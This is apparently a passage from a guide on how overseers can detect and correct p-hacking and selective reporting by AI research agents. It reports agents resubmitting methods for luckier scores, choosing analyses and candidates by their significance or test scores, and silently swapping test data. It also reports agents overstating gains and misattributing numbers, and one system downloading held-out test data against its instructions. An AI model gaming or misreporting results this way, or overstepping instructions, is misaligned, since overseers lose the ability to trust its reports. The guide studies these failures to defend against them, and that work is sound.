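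A mini-paper is less than a full preregistration because it does not predict an outcome or say what score would count as success. Agents also wrote each new one after seeing how earlier methods had scored. Freezing the text kept their explanations honest, but it did not stop them from trying about 150 methods for each fault and keeping the best. Some agents also resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which freezing the text did not prevent.

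### Preregister for a model that does not exist yet

Freezing a plan achieves little if the agent already knows what the data will show. It may have read about a public dataset during training, and it can query a released language model as often as it likes before writing the plan. In June 2026, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, proposed a way round the second problem. They had in mind studies in which a language model labels the data, for example by judging which of two food diaries has fewer calories. A researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the labels support the hypothesis. Their procedure has four steps:

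1. Develop the prompt, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Preregister all of these, along with a rule for which future models qualify. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, for instance by naming the companies and excluding small or specialised models.
3. Wait until a qualifying model comes out.
4. Run the frozen procedure on the first one that does, and report the result.

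Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model had to identify which of 100 peer reviews were AI-written. The reviews dated from 2020, before capable chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was presumably none. In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of consecutive days in food diaries, where the second day had fewer calories about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

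Of the 23 successful hacks on the review task, 17 (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) on the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven hacks had worked on the latest model by then, and six of them failed on the first qualifying model, released six days later. When Thomas and colleagues built real differences into the diary data, the next model detected those differences about as often as the original model did on a second measurement. A researcher would typically have had to wait about ten days for a new model.

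The failure rates need a baseline because 53% is a low threshold. As in the coin-calling test, chance alone clears it about 31% of the time. Combinations that had already worked on one model cleared it on the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% (44 of 184) for all usable diary results. Tuning the prompt on the old model therefore gave almost no advantage on the new one, and the procedure is meant to remove that advantage. On the review task, the advantage shrank but did not disappear, since hacks carried over 26% of the time, while only 12% of all results cleared the threshold.

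Waiting for a newer model would not be enough without a frozen plan. Thomas and colleagues found at least one working hack on four of the six models released after they had preregistered. The procedure suits only findings that should hold across language models, and so far they have tested it on just two yes-or-no tasks.

### A sample plan

Suppose an agent is testing whether a new training method makes a language model more honest. The plan below draws on Vaccaro's template, but its details are invented.

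| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new method produces a higher percentage of honest answers than the standard method |
| Models | One exact version of the base model, trained with each method on the same ten seeds, giving ten pairs |
| Test material | 500 questions that the overseer holds and the agent has not seen, with the full prompt attached |
| Outcome | Percentage of answers that a named version of a judge model marks as honest, using the attached instructions. Answers are 45 to 55 words long, to limit the effect of length on the judge |
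| Exclusions | None. Refusals, unreadable answers and answers of the wrong length count as not honest |
| Failed runs | Restart once with the same seed. After a second failure, drop the pair and say so |
| Sample size | Ten pairs, with no later additions. Differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in the pilot, so ten pairs give about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points |
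| Analysis | Two-tailed paired *t*-test, which tests whether the average difference within pairs is zero. No covariates |
| Decision rule | Claim an improvement only if the average difference favours the new method and p < 0.05. Otherwise report that the test detected no improvement |
| Pilot history | 14 prompts and 3 sets of judge instructions, tried on 100 other questions, with logs attached |
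| Exploratory analyses | Results by topic and by type of question |
| Freeze | Date, reviewer, and hashes of the plan and code. The agent sees no test scores until every run has finished |

A plan can allow for changes if it includes the rule for making them. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher promises to switch to harder questions from a reserve set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

Unplanned changes are sometimes reasonable too, but researchers have to report when they made them and what they knew at the time. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an evaluation of an autonomous research agent, changed its plan so that a pilot counted as the first run, and disclosed that the results of three later runs were already known. Van den Akker and colleagues dropped some hypotheses from their main comparison after preregistering it, then reported the analysis with and without them.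 The conclusion was the same, so readers did not have to decide whether the change was justified.

### Flawed designs

If the experiment has a flaw, preregistration ensures only that the agent carries out the flawed experiment as planned. Wei and colleagues tested their system on 150 deliberately flawed claims. In some, the patients and the healthy people were mostly scanned at different sites, so a difference between scanners could look like a difference between the groups. At its strictest setting, the system accepted none of the 150 claims. When the researchers removed the check for this kind of confounding but kept the frozen plans and the other checks, it accepted 24%.

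In the sample plan, limiting the length of answers would not correct for any bias the judge model had towards a confident tone. The agent could follow the plan exactly and still report an artefact, which is one of several kinds of flaw that preregistration doesn't prevent. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the experiment could answer the question, as well as whether the plan leaves choices open.

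### Label exploratory and confirmatory results

Preregistration can leave room for unplanned analyses. The overseer can let the agent explore one part of the data freely, then have it freeze a plan and test the best idea on the rest. A strict ban on unplanned analyses would waste the agent's ability to notice an odd pattern in thousands of outputs and try a dozen explanations within an hour.

A result is confirmatory only if the frozen plan specifies the hypothesis, the data and the test, and the frozen code produces the result. Everything else is exploratory, including a sensible correction the agent thought of after seeing the scores. Wei and colleagues apply this rule to follow-up analyses. A language model proposed revised analyses for 215 claims that had failed their checks, and 70 of the revisions passed every check on the original data. Only 17% of the revisions that the researchers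 then tested on held-out data passed. The standard was demanding, since even claims that had passed at the first attempt passed again only 25% of the time.

In a report, the labels belong next to the results. For the honesty experiment, the agent might write:

- **Confirmatory:** The new method raised honesty by 0.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.0 to 1.8, p = 0.54). The test detected no improvement.
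- **Exploratory:** Of ten topics, medical questions showed the largest gain, at 3.1 points. The agent picked out this topic after seeing the results.

The medical result may justify a new test, with its own plan and a fresh set of medical questions. Until an agent has run that test, the report's title and summary should say that the experiment detected no improvement.

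## Correct the p-value for the search behind it

Often nobody has fixed an analysis plan in advance, and the overseer receives a finding from an agent that has already explored the data. The reported p-value does not account for that search. The overseer can still get a usable p-value by testing the finding on data the agent has not seen, or by rerunning the agent to measure how much the search distorted the result.

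### Test once on untouched data

The simplest remedy is to split the data at random. The agent explores one part and settles on a finding, then runs a single test of it on the other part. That test's p-value needs no correction, no matter how many analyses the agent tried first, because chance patterns in one part do not carry over to the other. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) points out that this works for any kind of search, formal or informal.

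The overseer has to split the data before the agent searches it. Suppose the agent explored the whole dataset and reported p = 0.03, and the overseer then repeats its test on a random half. Even if there is no effect, the result will be significant again about 27% of the time, because that half was part of the data that produced the first result by chance. A human researcher can't forget data they have already seen, but an overseer can start a new agent session with no memory of the first and give it only half the data. The request must not mention the first finding, and the new agent may report a different one.

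The main drawback of splitting the data is lower statistical power. A test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the full dataset has about a 51% chance in half of it. The agent also has less data to explore, so it may pick a worse hypothesis, a problem that *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) notes. The two parts need not be equal, though *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) cites simulations in which an even split was a good compromise.

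*Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025) explains that related observations have to stay in the same part of a data split. If an agent asks a model five versions of each question, all five versions of a given question belong in the same part. The overseer should also make one split and keep to it. Different random splits can lead to different findings, so an agent could p-hack by trying several and reporting the best.

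Sometimes the data can't be split into one part for selecting a result and another for testing it. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) gives the example of picking a winner from candidates with one measurement each. If an agent trains ten models by ten methods and has only one score for each, it has no second score with which to test the winner.

The untouched part can also be used for only one test. Suppose an agent writes 100 rules that guess the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, and gets each rule's score. It reverses every rule that scored below 50% and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined rule will get about 60% of those 1,000 questions right, but only about 50% of new ones. The agent never saw an individual answer, but it learned enough from the 100 scores to fit the combined rule to those questions.

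*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to reuse held-out data more safely. The method uses differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much an answer reveals about any single record. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) argues that the method tolerates only a limited number of bad hypotheses, and that a researcher who explores freely would soon reach that limit. Agents can propose hundreds of hypotheses in an afternoon, so it is safer to run one test on the held-out data and then treat the data as seen.

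### Why the agent's own correction is not enough

Agents often try to correct for their own searches. The usual tool is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict but treats the smallest p-value the same way.

Both methods need a list of tests fixed before anyone sees the data, and the list has to include every analysis the agent might have reported on any dataset. An agent usually counts only the tests it ran, and that number depends on what it saw along the way, which is the problem of forking paths again.

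Gunsilius and colleagues show how much the count of tests can vary. On the minimum-wage task, GPT-6.1-Sol reported a p-value of 0.027, counted 26 tests and corrected the p-value to 0.70. When they reran it on parts of the same data, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests. At least a quarter of the reruns chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. Across all the reruns it chose 129 different analyses, and correcting for even 38 would raise 0.027 to 1. Correcting for 26 tests was therefore not enough to make the p-value valid, although the result was already no longer significant after that correction.

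Even with a fixed list of candidates, a correction can be unreliable when the wrong one wins. Neufeld and colleagues simulated contests in which one candidate was truly better than the rest, and calculated a Bonferroni-corrected 90% interval for whichever candidate scored highest. The intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate had won. A researcher who cares only about the average error rate may accept this, but an overseer judging one particular finding needs a correction that holds for that finding.

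Agents also apply their corrections inconsistently. In the simulations with no effects, Sol and the two Claude models corrected nearly all their significant main findings, while GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. The corrected p-value appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the reports, depending on the model. In other simulations, which had a real effect, Sol chose the same analysis on 49 datasets. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of those runs and made no correction in the other nine, so it could reach opposite conclusions from nearly identical evidence.

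### Replay the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring the agent's selection directly. An overseer cannot send a human researcher back to the start with no memory and slightly different data, but can do this with an agent as often as the budget allows. The replay test goes as follows:

1. The overseer saves the code for the agent's chosen analysis and asks the agent to state its outcome, participants, statistical model and null hypothesis.
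2. A program draws many random subsamples of the data, each containing perhaps a tenth of the participants, and runs the saved code on every one.
3. The program labels a subsample favourable if the saved analysis gives a p-value at or below the one the agent reported, and unfavourable otherwise.
4. The overseer reruns the agent on subsamples of both kinds, using the original request.
5. Each new run states which analysis it chose, and then the agent or a separate reviewer decides whether this matches the original. Different wording or code does not matter, but a different outcome or group of participants does.
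6. The overseer compares how often the agent chose the original analysis when it looked favourable with how often it would choose it overall.

If the two rates are equal, the agent's choice of analysis did not depend on the result, and the reported p-value needs no correction. If the agent chooses the analysis more often when the result looks good, the p-value has to be raised.

The subsamples contain no duplicates. The bootstrap, a more common way of resampling, draws people with replacement, so some appear twice, and an agent that noticed the duplicates might behave differently. Sorting the subsamples first saves money because running finished code costs little. In some of the experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the code took to run.

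### Derive the correction

Call the reported p-value *t*. The overseer wants to know how often this analysis would give a p-value of *t* or less if the null hypothesis were true, counting only the occasions on which the agent chooses it. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of one event given another to the reverse, gives

P(p ≤ *t* | chosen) = P(p ≤ *t*) × P(chosen | p ≤ *t*) / P(chosen)

For an analysis fixed in advance, the chance of a p-value of *t* or less under the null hypothesis is simply *t*. The remaining fraction is the selection multiplier, so

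corrected p-value = *t* × selection multiplier

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. The overseer reruns it on 1,000 favourable subsamples and 1,000 unfavourable ones, and it chooses the original analysis 253 times and 100 times respectively. The overall rate is not the average of 25.3% and 10%, because under the null hypothesis only 3% of datasets would be favourable. It is

0.03 × 25.3% + 0.97 × 10% = 10.46%

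The multiplier is 25.3 / 10.46, or 2.42. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.03 × 2.42, or about 0.073, so the finding is no longer significant.

If an agent chose this analysis only when it looked favourable, the multiplier would be 1/0.03, or about 33, and the corrected p-value would be 1. The multiplier can also be below 1 if the agent tends to avoid the analysis when it looks favourable.

### How well replay works

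Gunsilius and colleagues first tried the method on a simple program whose exact correction they could calculate. The program usually picked the smallest of six p-values and otherwise chose at random. The replay test gave the same verdict as the exact correction 96% of the time with 25 reruns on each kind of subsample, and 99.8% with 1,000.

They then applied the test to Luna's findings from the simulations with no effects, 98% of which had been significant. The test counts a finding as significant only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence band around the corrected p-value is below 0.05. After 640 reruns per finding, 5 of 99 passed. On real data with placebo treatments, 6 of 102 passed, compared with 97% before the correction. These rates are close to the intended 5%, though with so few datasets the true rates could be about twice as high.

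The test was better at rejecting these findings than at giving them an accurate p-value. Luna chose its original analysis in 10% of reruns on favourable subsamples and 0.3% of reruns on other subsamples, implying a typical multiplier of about 19. For 19 of the 99 findings, Luna chose the original analysis in none of the reruns, in which case the test treats a finding as not significant. Even among findings for which Luna chose the original analysis again on a favourable subsample, the 95% interval for the corrected p-value averaged 0.71 in width, on a scale from 0 to 1.

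Real effects are harder to detect after the correction. The table shows how often each test detected an effect when the imaginary programme did raise employment. The middle row, calculated from the first, shows how often the same test would detect the effect using a random half of the data.

| Test | Employment up 6.2 points | Employment up 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Employment test chosen in advance, all data | 79% | 99% |
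| Employment test chosen in advance, half the data | 50% | 86% |
| Replay test of Luna's finding, all data | 49% | 88% |

Replay therefore loses about as much power as setting aside half the data. The comparison is slightly biased against replay, since Luna sometimes chose an outcome that the programme had not changed, while the middle row assumes the agent picks the right one. Replay also has the advantage that the overseer can use it after the agent has seen all the data.

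### Two real datasets

In the first application, Gunsilius and colleagues presented themselves to Luna as a researcher working with groups that favour more open immigration. They gave it survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries and asked for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. Luna's answer went against the groups' position. In countries where the immigrant share was 10 percentage points higher, support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123).

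Luna had tested six outcomes and picked this one because it had "the clearest negative estimate". Earlier, it had described testing the remaining outcomes as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But in the reruns, Luna chose the same analysis more often on favourable subsamples (79 of 500) than on unfavourable ones (32 of 500), which gave a multiplier of 2.42. This raised the p-value to 0.030, and the upper end of the confidence band also stayed below 0.05, so the finding remained significant.

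The second application used the minimum-wage study, which compared 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Luna reported that the rise had added about three employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). After 3,000 reruns, the multiplier was 1.72 and the corrected p-value was 0.043. The upper end of the band was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed the test.

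Sol's multiplier of 1.98 raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.053, far below the 0.70 that Sol's own correction gave. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had declined to pick the strongest result, had a multiplier of 1.00, so its p-value stayed at 0.041. Three agents reported similar p-values for the same data, and only the reruns showed that one of them had not chosen its analysis for its significance.

### What replay needs

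The saved test has to be one that would give accurate p-values if the analysis had been fixed in advance. The agent has to describe its analysis accurately, or nobody can tell whether two runs match. The request also has to be independent of the data. If a user kept rewording it until the agent found something, the overseer can't account for those attempts by rerunning the agent.

The correction also assumes that the agent favours good-looking results at least as strongly on small subsamples as on the full data, which is harder to check. A pattern that guides the agent's choice in data on 2,000 people may not be visible in data on 200, so the multiplier could be too low. More reruns would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't fix this error. Larger subsamples cause a different problem, because they resemble the original dataset and share the chance patterns that attracted the agent.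 Both applications used subsamples of more than a third of the data, compared with a tenth in the simulations, so their corrections are less certain than the confidence bands indicate.

The method also works only if the agent chooses the original analysis fairly often. A request to "find me something interesting" could produce a different analysis every time, and then even thousands of reruns would provide little information. With a narrower question, the test needs fewer reruns and is more informative.

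The experiments used between 240 and 3,000 reruns per finding. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 per run for their agents. At that price, 640 reruns would cost about $1,100 and 3,000 would cost about $5,000. Dividing the reruns between favourable and unfavourable subsamples cut the number needed by a factor of three to five, and a small pilot can show how to divide them. The overseer should fix the total in advance, because adding reruns until the corrected p-value falls below 0.05 would itself be p-hacking.

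### Compare the claim with other reasonable analyses

The replay test keeps the agent and its request the same and varies the data. Miao and colleagues instead keep the data the same and use the m-value, short for "multiverse value", to measure how extreme a claim is among all the claims that reasonable analyses would have produced. To calculate it, they find the share of analyses with a result at or below the claim and the share at or above it, then double the smaller share. If 2% of reasonable analyses give an estimate at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04.

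The idea builds on multiverse analysis, which Gelman helped develop and in which researchers run every reasonable combination of analysis choices and report all the results. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a similar method, the specification curve, which orders the estimates from lowest to highest and shows which choices produced each one. Researchers traditionally had to list the options for both methods by hand, which is slow and limits the results to the choices that one team thought of.

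Miao and colleagues use agents to produce the list, a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap. For the question about immigration and welfare, they added 20 agents with no stated belief to the 40 that had opposing personas. They kept every analysis the agents tried, including those the agents chose not to report. Of about 6,000 analyses, 4,392 passed a methodological review by another AI model, and 71% of these gave a negative estimate. The whole set cost about $100.

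They then compared it with 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been typical draws from the same set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Of the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant ones. One human analysis had an estimate 12 standard errors below zero, which would normally be overwhelming evidence, but its m-value was 0.03.

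Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. That is plausible, but the excess could have other causes. About 20% of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents had not tried. The agents' analyses had also been through a review that the human ones apparently had not, so some of the extreme human results may be mistakes. And the 897 human analyses came from 42 teams, about 21 per team, so a few unusual teams could account for many of the extremes.

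An m-value also depends on which analyses are in the reference set. Adding agents with more extreme views would make an extreme claim look more ordinary without any change to the claim or the data. The m-value also depends on what the reviewer considers reasonable, and the reviewer agreed with the majority of human experts on only 28 of 40 analyses. Changing the agents mattered less in the one test of this, where 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold after the team rebuilt the set with Codex.

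Reference sets from newer models might be narrower, which would make more claims look extreme. The personas are meant to make the agents explore widely, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that Sonnet 5.5 and Luna no longer reported significant results to match their personas.

Luna's immigration finding shows how the two methods can give different results. Gunsilius and colleagues collected 811 analyses from runs with three versions of the request, and about 12% had results at least as negative as Luna's. The m-value was 0.23, so the finding was not unusual among the alternatives. But the replay test had shown that Luna was more likely to choose this analysis when it looked significant. An agent can favour significant results and still end up with a typical one, particularly when most analyses point the same way.

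A small m-value means that the conclusion depends on choices that other competent researchers would not have made, so somebody should examine those choices. The claim may still be true, because the most careful analysis may be an unusual one.

### Choose a method

If unused data exist, the overseer should test the finding on them. If the agent has seen all the data, the overseer can replay the agent, provided the same model and setup are still available. The m-value needs only the data and the question, so it also works for claims from people or from an agent that nobody can run any more.

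| Method | What it corrects | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data splitting | Any search within the first part | The parts are independent, and the agent uses the second only once | An even split cuts 80% power to about 51% |
| Bonferroni or Holm | The number of tests on a list | Somebody fixed the list in advance, and it covers everything the agent could report | No reruns, but power falls as the list grows |
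| Replay test | The agent's tendency to choose an analysis when it looks good | The request did not depend on the data, and the agent selects in a similar way on subsamples | Hundreds or thousands of reruns, and about as much power as an even split |
| m-value | Nothing directly, but it shows how unusual a claim is | The collected analyses represent what reasonable researchers would do | About $100 for the immigration question |

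None of these methods can detect an artefact that affects every analysis. If a judge model gives longer answers higher marks for honesty, for example, the false gain will appear in both halves of a split dataset. An agent that always chooses the same comparison will have a multiplier of 1. If every reasonable analysis uses the judge's marks, the m-value will be unremarkable too.

Errors in the data can have the same effect. Gunsilius and colleagues noticed that the immigration file released by Miao and colleagues listed some respondents under the wrong country, probably because of a faulty merge when the team prepared it for release. They rebuilt the file from the original survey archive and found a similar gap between the personas. Splitting or resampling the faulty file would have left those respondents in the wrong countries.

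## Compare the written report with the full record of the work

A finished paper describes the analysis its author kept. A reader can judge whether that analysis makes sense, but usually can't see how many others the author ran or whether each number came from the run it is supposed to describe.

Critics of parapsychology have long worried about the file drawer, the studies that researchers finish but never publish. Bem's abandoned pilots raise the same problem, since critics could only estimate how many there were. An AI agent works on a computer that can record every command, run and score as it happens, so an overseer can count the agent's abandoned pilots.

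### What two early systems left out of their papers

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run experiments and write them up as papers. Both ran on models that are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the methods for catching the errors are still useful.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to develop a program that learns the rule from examples. Luo and colleagues used this task to look for four failures.

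The first was choosing easy benchmarks. They offered each system 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, under random names, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections, whatever order the list was in. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty when it had no information about earlier results. When it was given the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

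Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test answers to find out whether the systems peeked at them. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Six of the 40 runs exceeded the limit, three of them with a perfect 100%, but the logs and code showed no peeking. The systems had replaced the test data with a smaller sample or with data they had generated themselves. Their papers did not always disclose this, so a reader could see a perfect score without learning that it came from a different test.

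Luo and colleagues also found no clear sign that the systems picked whichever metric made them look better. The test gave the systems two equally reasonable metrics, with errors added to lower one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which metric came first in the instructions, while The AI Scientist v2 sometimes ignored both and reported something else.

The fourth failure was selecting results by their test scores. Researchers normally compare versions of a method on validation data and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and picked five candidate experiments from each, whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. They then made a copy with the test scores reversed, so the best candidate had the worst test score. Each system chose which candidate to take forward, 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with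 the reversed ones. A system that ignored the test scores would choose the same way with either set.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
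| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. Choosing a method by its test score inflates the reported result even if every score is accurate. Suppose five methods would each get 80% of questions right in the long run, and the test has 500 questions. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.8 percentage points. If the methods' errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about 82%, and the paper would report that score for a method that is no better than the other four.

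### What reviewers can see without the record

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could detect these failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and used a language model to identify them. The model was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selection by test score, adding the logs and code raised the share of cases it detected from 32% to 67%.

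The 74% figure comes with many false alarms. The model caught 78% of the failures but flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 10 in every 100 real projects had a given failure, it would flag about 8 of those and 27 of the others, so most of its flags would be wrong. Luo and colleagues planted some of the failures by hand, editing the code and logs to match. Failures that arise naturally may be easier or harder to spot. A newer model would probably do better with the logs, but no model can detect a failure from the paper alone if the paper contains no evidence of it.

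In Miao and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%) produced by agents with opposing beliefs. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field checked 40 of the analyses without knowing that an AI had produced them. Three reviewers assessed each one, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between the two sides of any question, even though the two sides had reached different conclusions.

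The reviewers saw a summary of each analysis, with its outcome, sample, covariates and statistical model, which is roughly what a published paper provides. They judged whether the analysis had an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Most had none. The bias came from which analyses each agent tried and which one it reported, and the summary included neither. The human reviewers also disagreed with one another fairly often, so even their verdicts on the methods were uncertain. None of the reviewers saw the logs, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have spotted the selection with the full record.

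### Real numbers from the wrong run

A log also lets an overseer check individual numbers, though this is harder than searching for them. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each tackled 15 open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Most of the failures it recorded were mismatches between the paper and the work. In one, the agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 passes through the data, but the logs showed 320. In another, the agent claimed ten seeds but had run nine.

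To see what was wrong with the numbers, the team labelled 256 of them by hand, from 18 submissions. They set aside 45 that were not results and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Only 6 were missing from the agents' files. The other 47 were in the files but belonged to something else. After adjustment for how the team chose the sample, these misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

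One agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported the baseline's score as the new method's. A third reported that its method needed 1.57 times as many operations, but 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken. These errors look more like careless record-keeping than fabrication, although their cause is not clear from the files. Two members of the research team assigned the labels, which cover only one benchmark, so the proportion could be different elsewhere.

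A simple search of the files would have missed between 87% and 95% of these unsupported numbers, because a matching value appeared somewhere. When the team deliberately changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something. Finding 91% somewhere in the logs of a large project is therefore poor evidence that the method scored 91%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It accepts a number only if the match is better than for nearby false values. Of the 85 numbers it accepted, it attributed 78 (92%) correctly. But it accepts only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest are fine, so an overseer should treat the rest as unchecked rather than false.

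Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised about 95% of the properly sourced numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. In the part of the sample that the team had not used for tuning, both accepted 52 numbers, of which 51 were properly sourced. An overseer can let the program approve what it can, use the language model to sort the rest, and have a person check the doubtful cases.

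### Overstated gains and abandoned claims

Owen and Bye (2026) answer the question *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". They summarize a report of the same title (Owen, 2026) on a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

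According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents in that test carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. They mentioned this briefly or not at all, although their transcripts show they did it knowingly. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Epoch AI removed the selection its rules did not allow. Every submitted score came from a real run, so an overseer checking the scores one at a time would not have found the problem without also seeing the other runs.

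Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found the opposite behaviour. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues went through the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results when the evidence went against them. In one project, a late test on a rival method overturned the main claim, and the agent accepted this. In the other, a replication seemed to reverse the negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

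The different goals may explain the contrast. Epoch AI's agents had a score to raise, and picking the luckiest run raises it. The agents in the other study had an open question and a reviewer looking for weaknesses, so caution may have served them better. They also knew that researchers were evaluating them. That study covered only two papers and five runs in all, including pilots, so it shows that an agent can report unwelcome results, but not how often agents do.

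A clean record did not make those papers reliable either, because an agent can disclose every run and still draw the wrong conclusion. One reviewer thought the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the data. The agents had also abandoned ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as substantive findings.

### Audit agents

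Few people will read thousands of pages of logs, so the obvious reader is another agent. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system designed for this. The system saves its state after every request to a component agent and labels each stored version of the code with the step that produced it. An audit agent can then search this record and answer questions about it. In the version used for review, the audit agent has no tools for writing or editing files.

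A test of the arrangement used 50 claims from one of the system's reports, 25 of them altered to make the results look better. The auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, had to find the altered ones. Its F1 score combines the share of altered claims it flagged with the share of flagged claims that were in fact altered. A perfect score is 1, and flagging every claim would score 0.67. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report.

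The organisation of the record also mattered. The auditor did worse on two other research systems, whose logs were less orderly. In one case, the original report included a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to give its final score. Queen and colleagues deleted the warning, and all three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was spread across separate experiments. That is worrying because audits most need to find this kind of selection.

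They also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the saved records and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.50. The groups are tiny, and the second had both the records and the agent, so the study can't show how much the agent contributed.

The most persuasive case was an error that nobody had planted. While building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, the system had downloaded held-out test data against its instructions. An audit agent traced some saved predictions back to the download and identified the round in which this happened. Queen and colleagues restored the project to the end of the previous round, blocked the source and reran the later rounds. Without the saved versions, they would probably have had to discard the whole project.

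These audits check whether a claim agrees with the record, but a claim can agree with the record and still be false. The planted errors were also fairly easy to catch, because an intact record contradicted each of them. If an agent uses a bad definition from the beginning, its report and its logs will agree. In a genetics project, the system treated genes as related because their names began with the same letters. An audit exposed this, but somebody had to know enough biology to see why it was wrong.

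### How to audit an agent's record

The overseer's own system should write the log, because an agent that keeps its own records can leave things out. For each run, the log should record the start and end times, the exact code, the settings and seed, a hash of every data file, all the scores, and whether the run finished, crashed or was stopped early by the agent. It should also record every time code read the test data. The agent may read the log but must not be able to edit or delete it.

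The log should cover the whole project, not just the last session. If a user starts an agent five times and keeps the fifth attempt, the log of that attempt will look complete even though it omits the other four. The overseer can check the log against the computing bill. If the provider charged for 100 hours of processor time but the logged runs add up to 60, the overseer should find out what happened in the other 40.

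Next, a program lists every run that bears on the report's question and marks whether the agent reported it. For each unreported run, the overseer finds out why the agent dropped it and whether the agent had already seen its score. Suppose an agent reports that a training method raised honesty by an average of 2 percentage points over ten seeds, but the log shows 16 seeds. Two crashed before producing a score, and the agent dropped four others after seeing that they showed no gain. The average over the 14 completed runs is 1.4 points. Leaving out the two crashed runs is probably harmless, unless the new method makes crashes more likely, but the agent had no good reason to drop the other four.

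The count should include training runs, analyses, and every time the agent scored anything on the test data. The count is a minimum because forking paths may not appear in the log. If it reveals an unreported search, the overseer still needs new data or a replay test to find out whether the finding holds.

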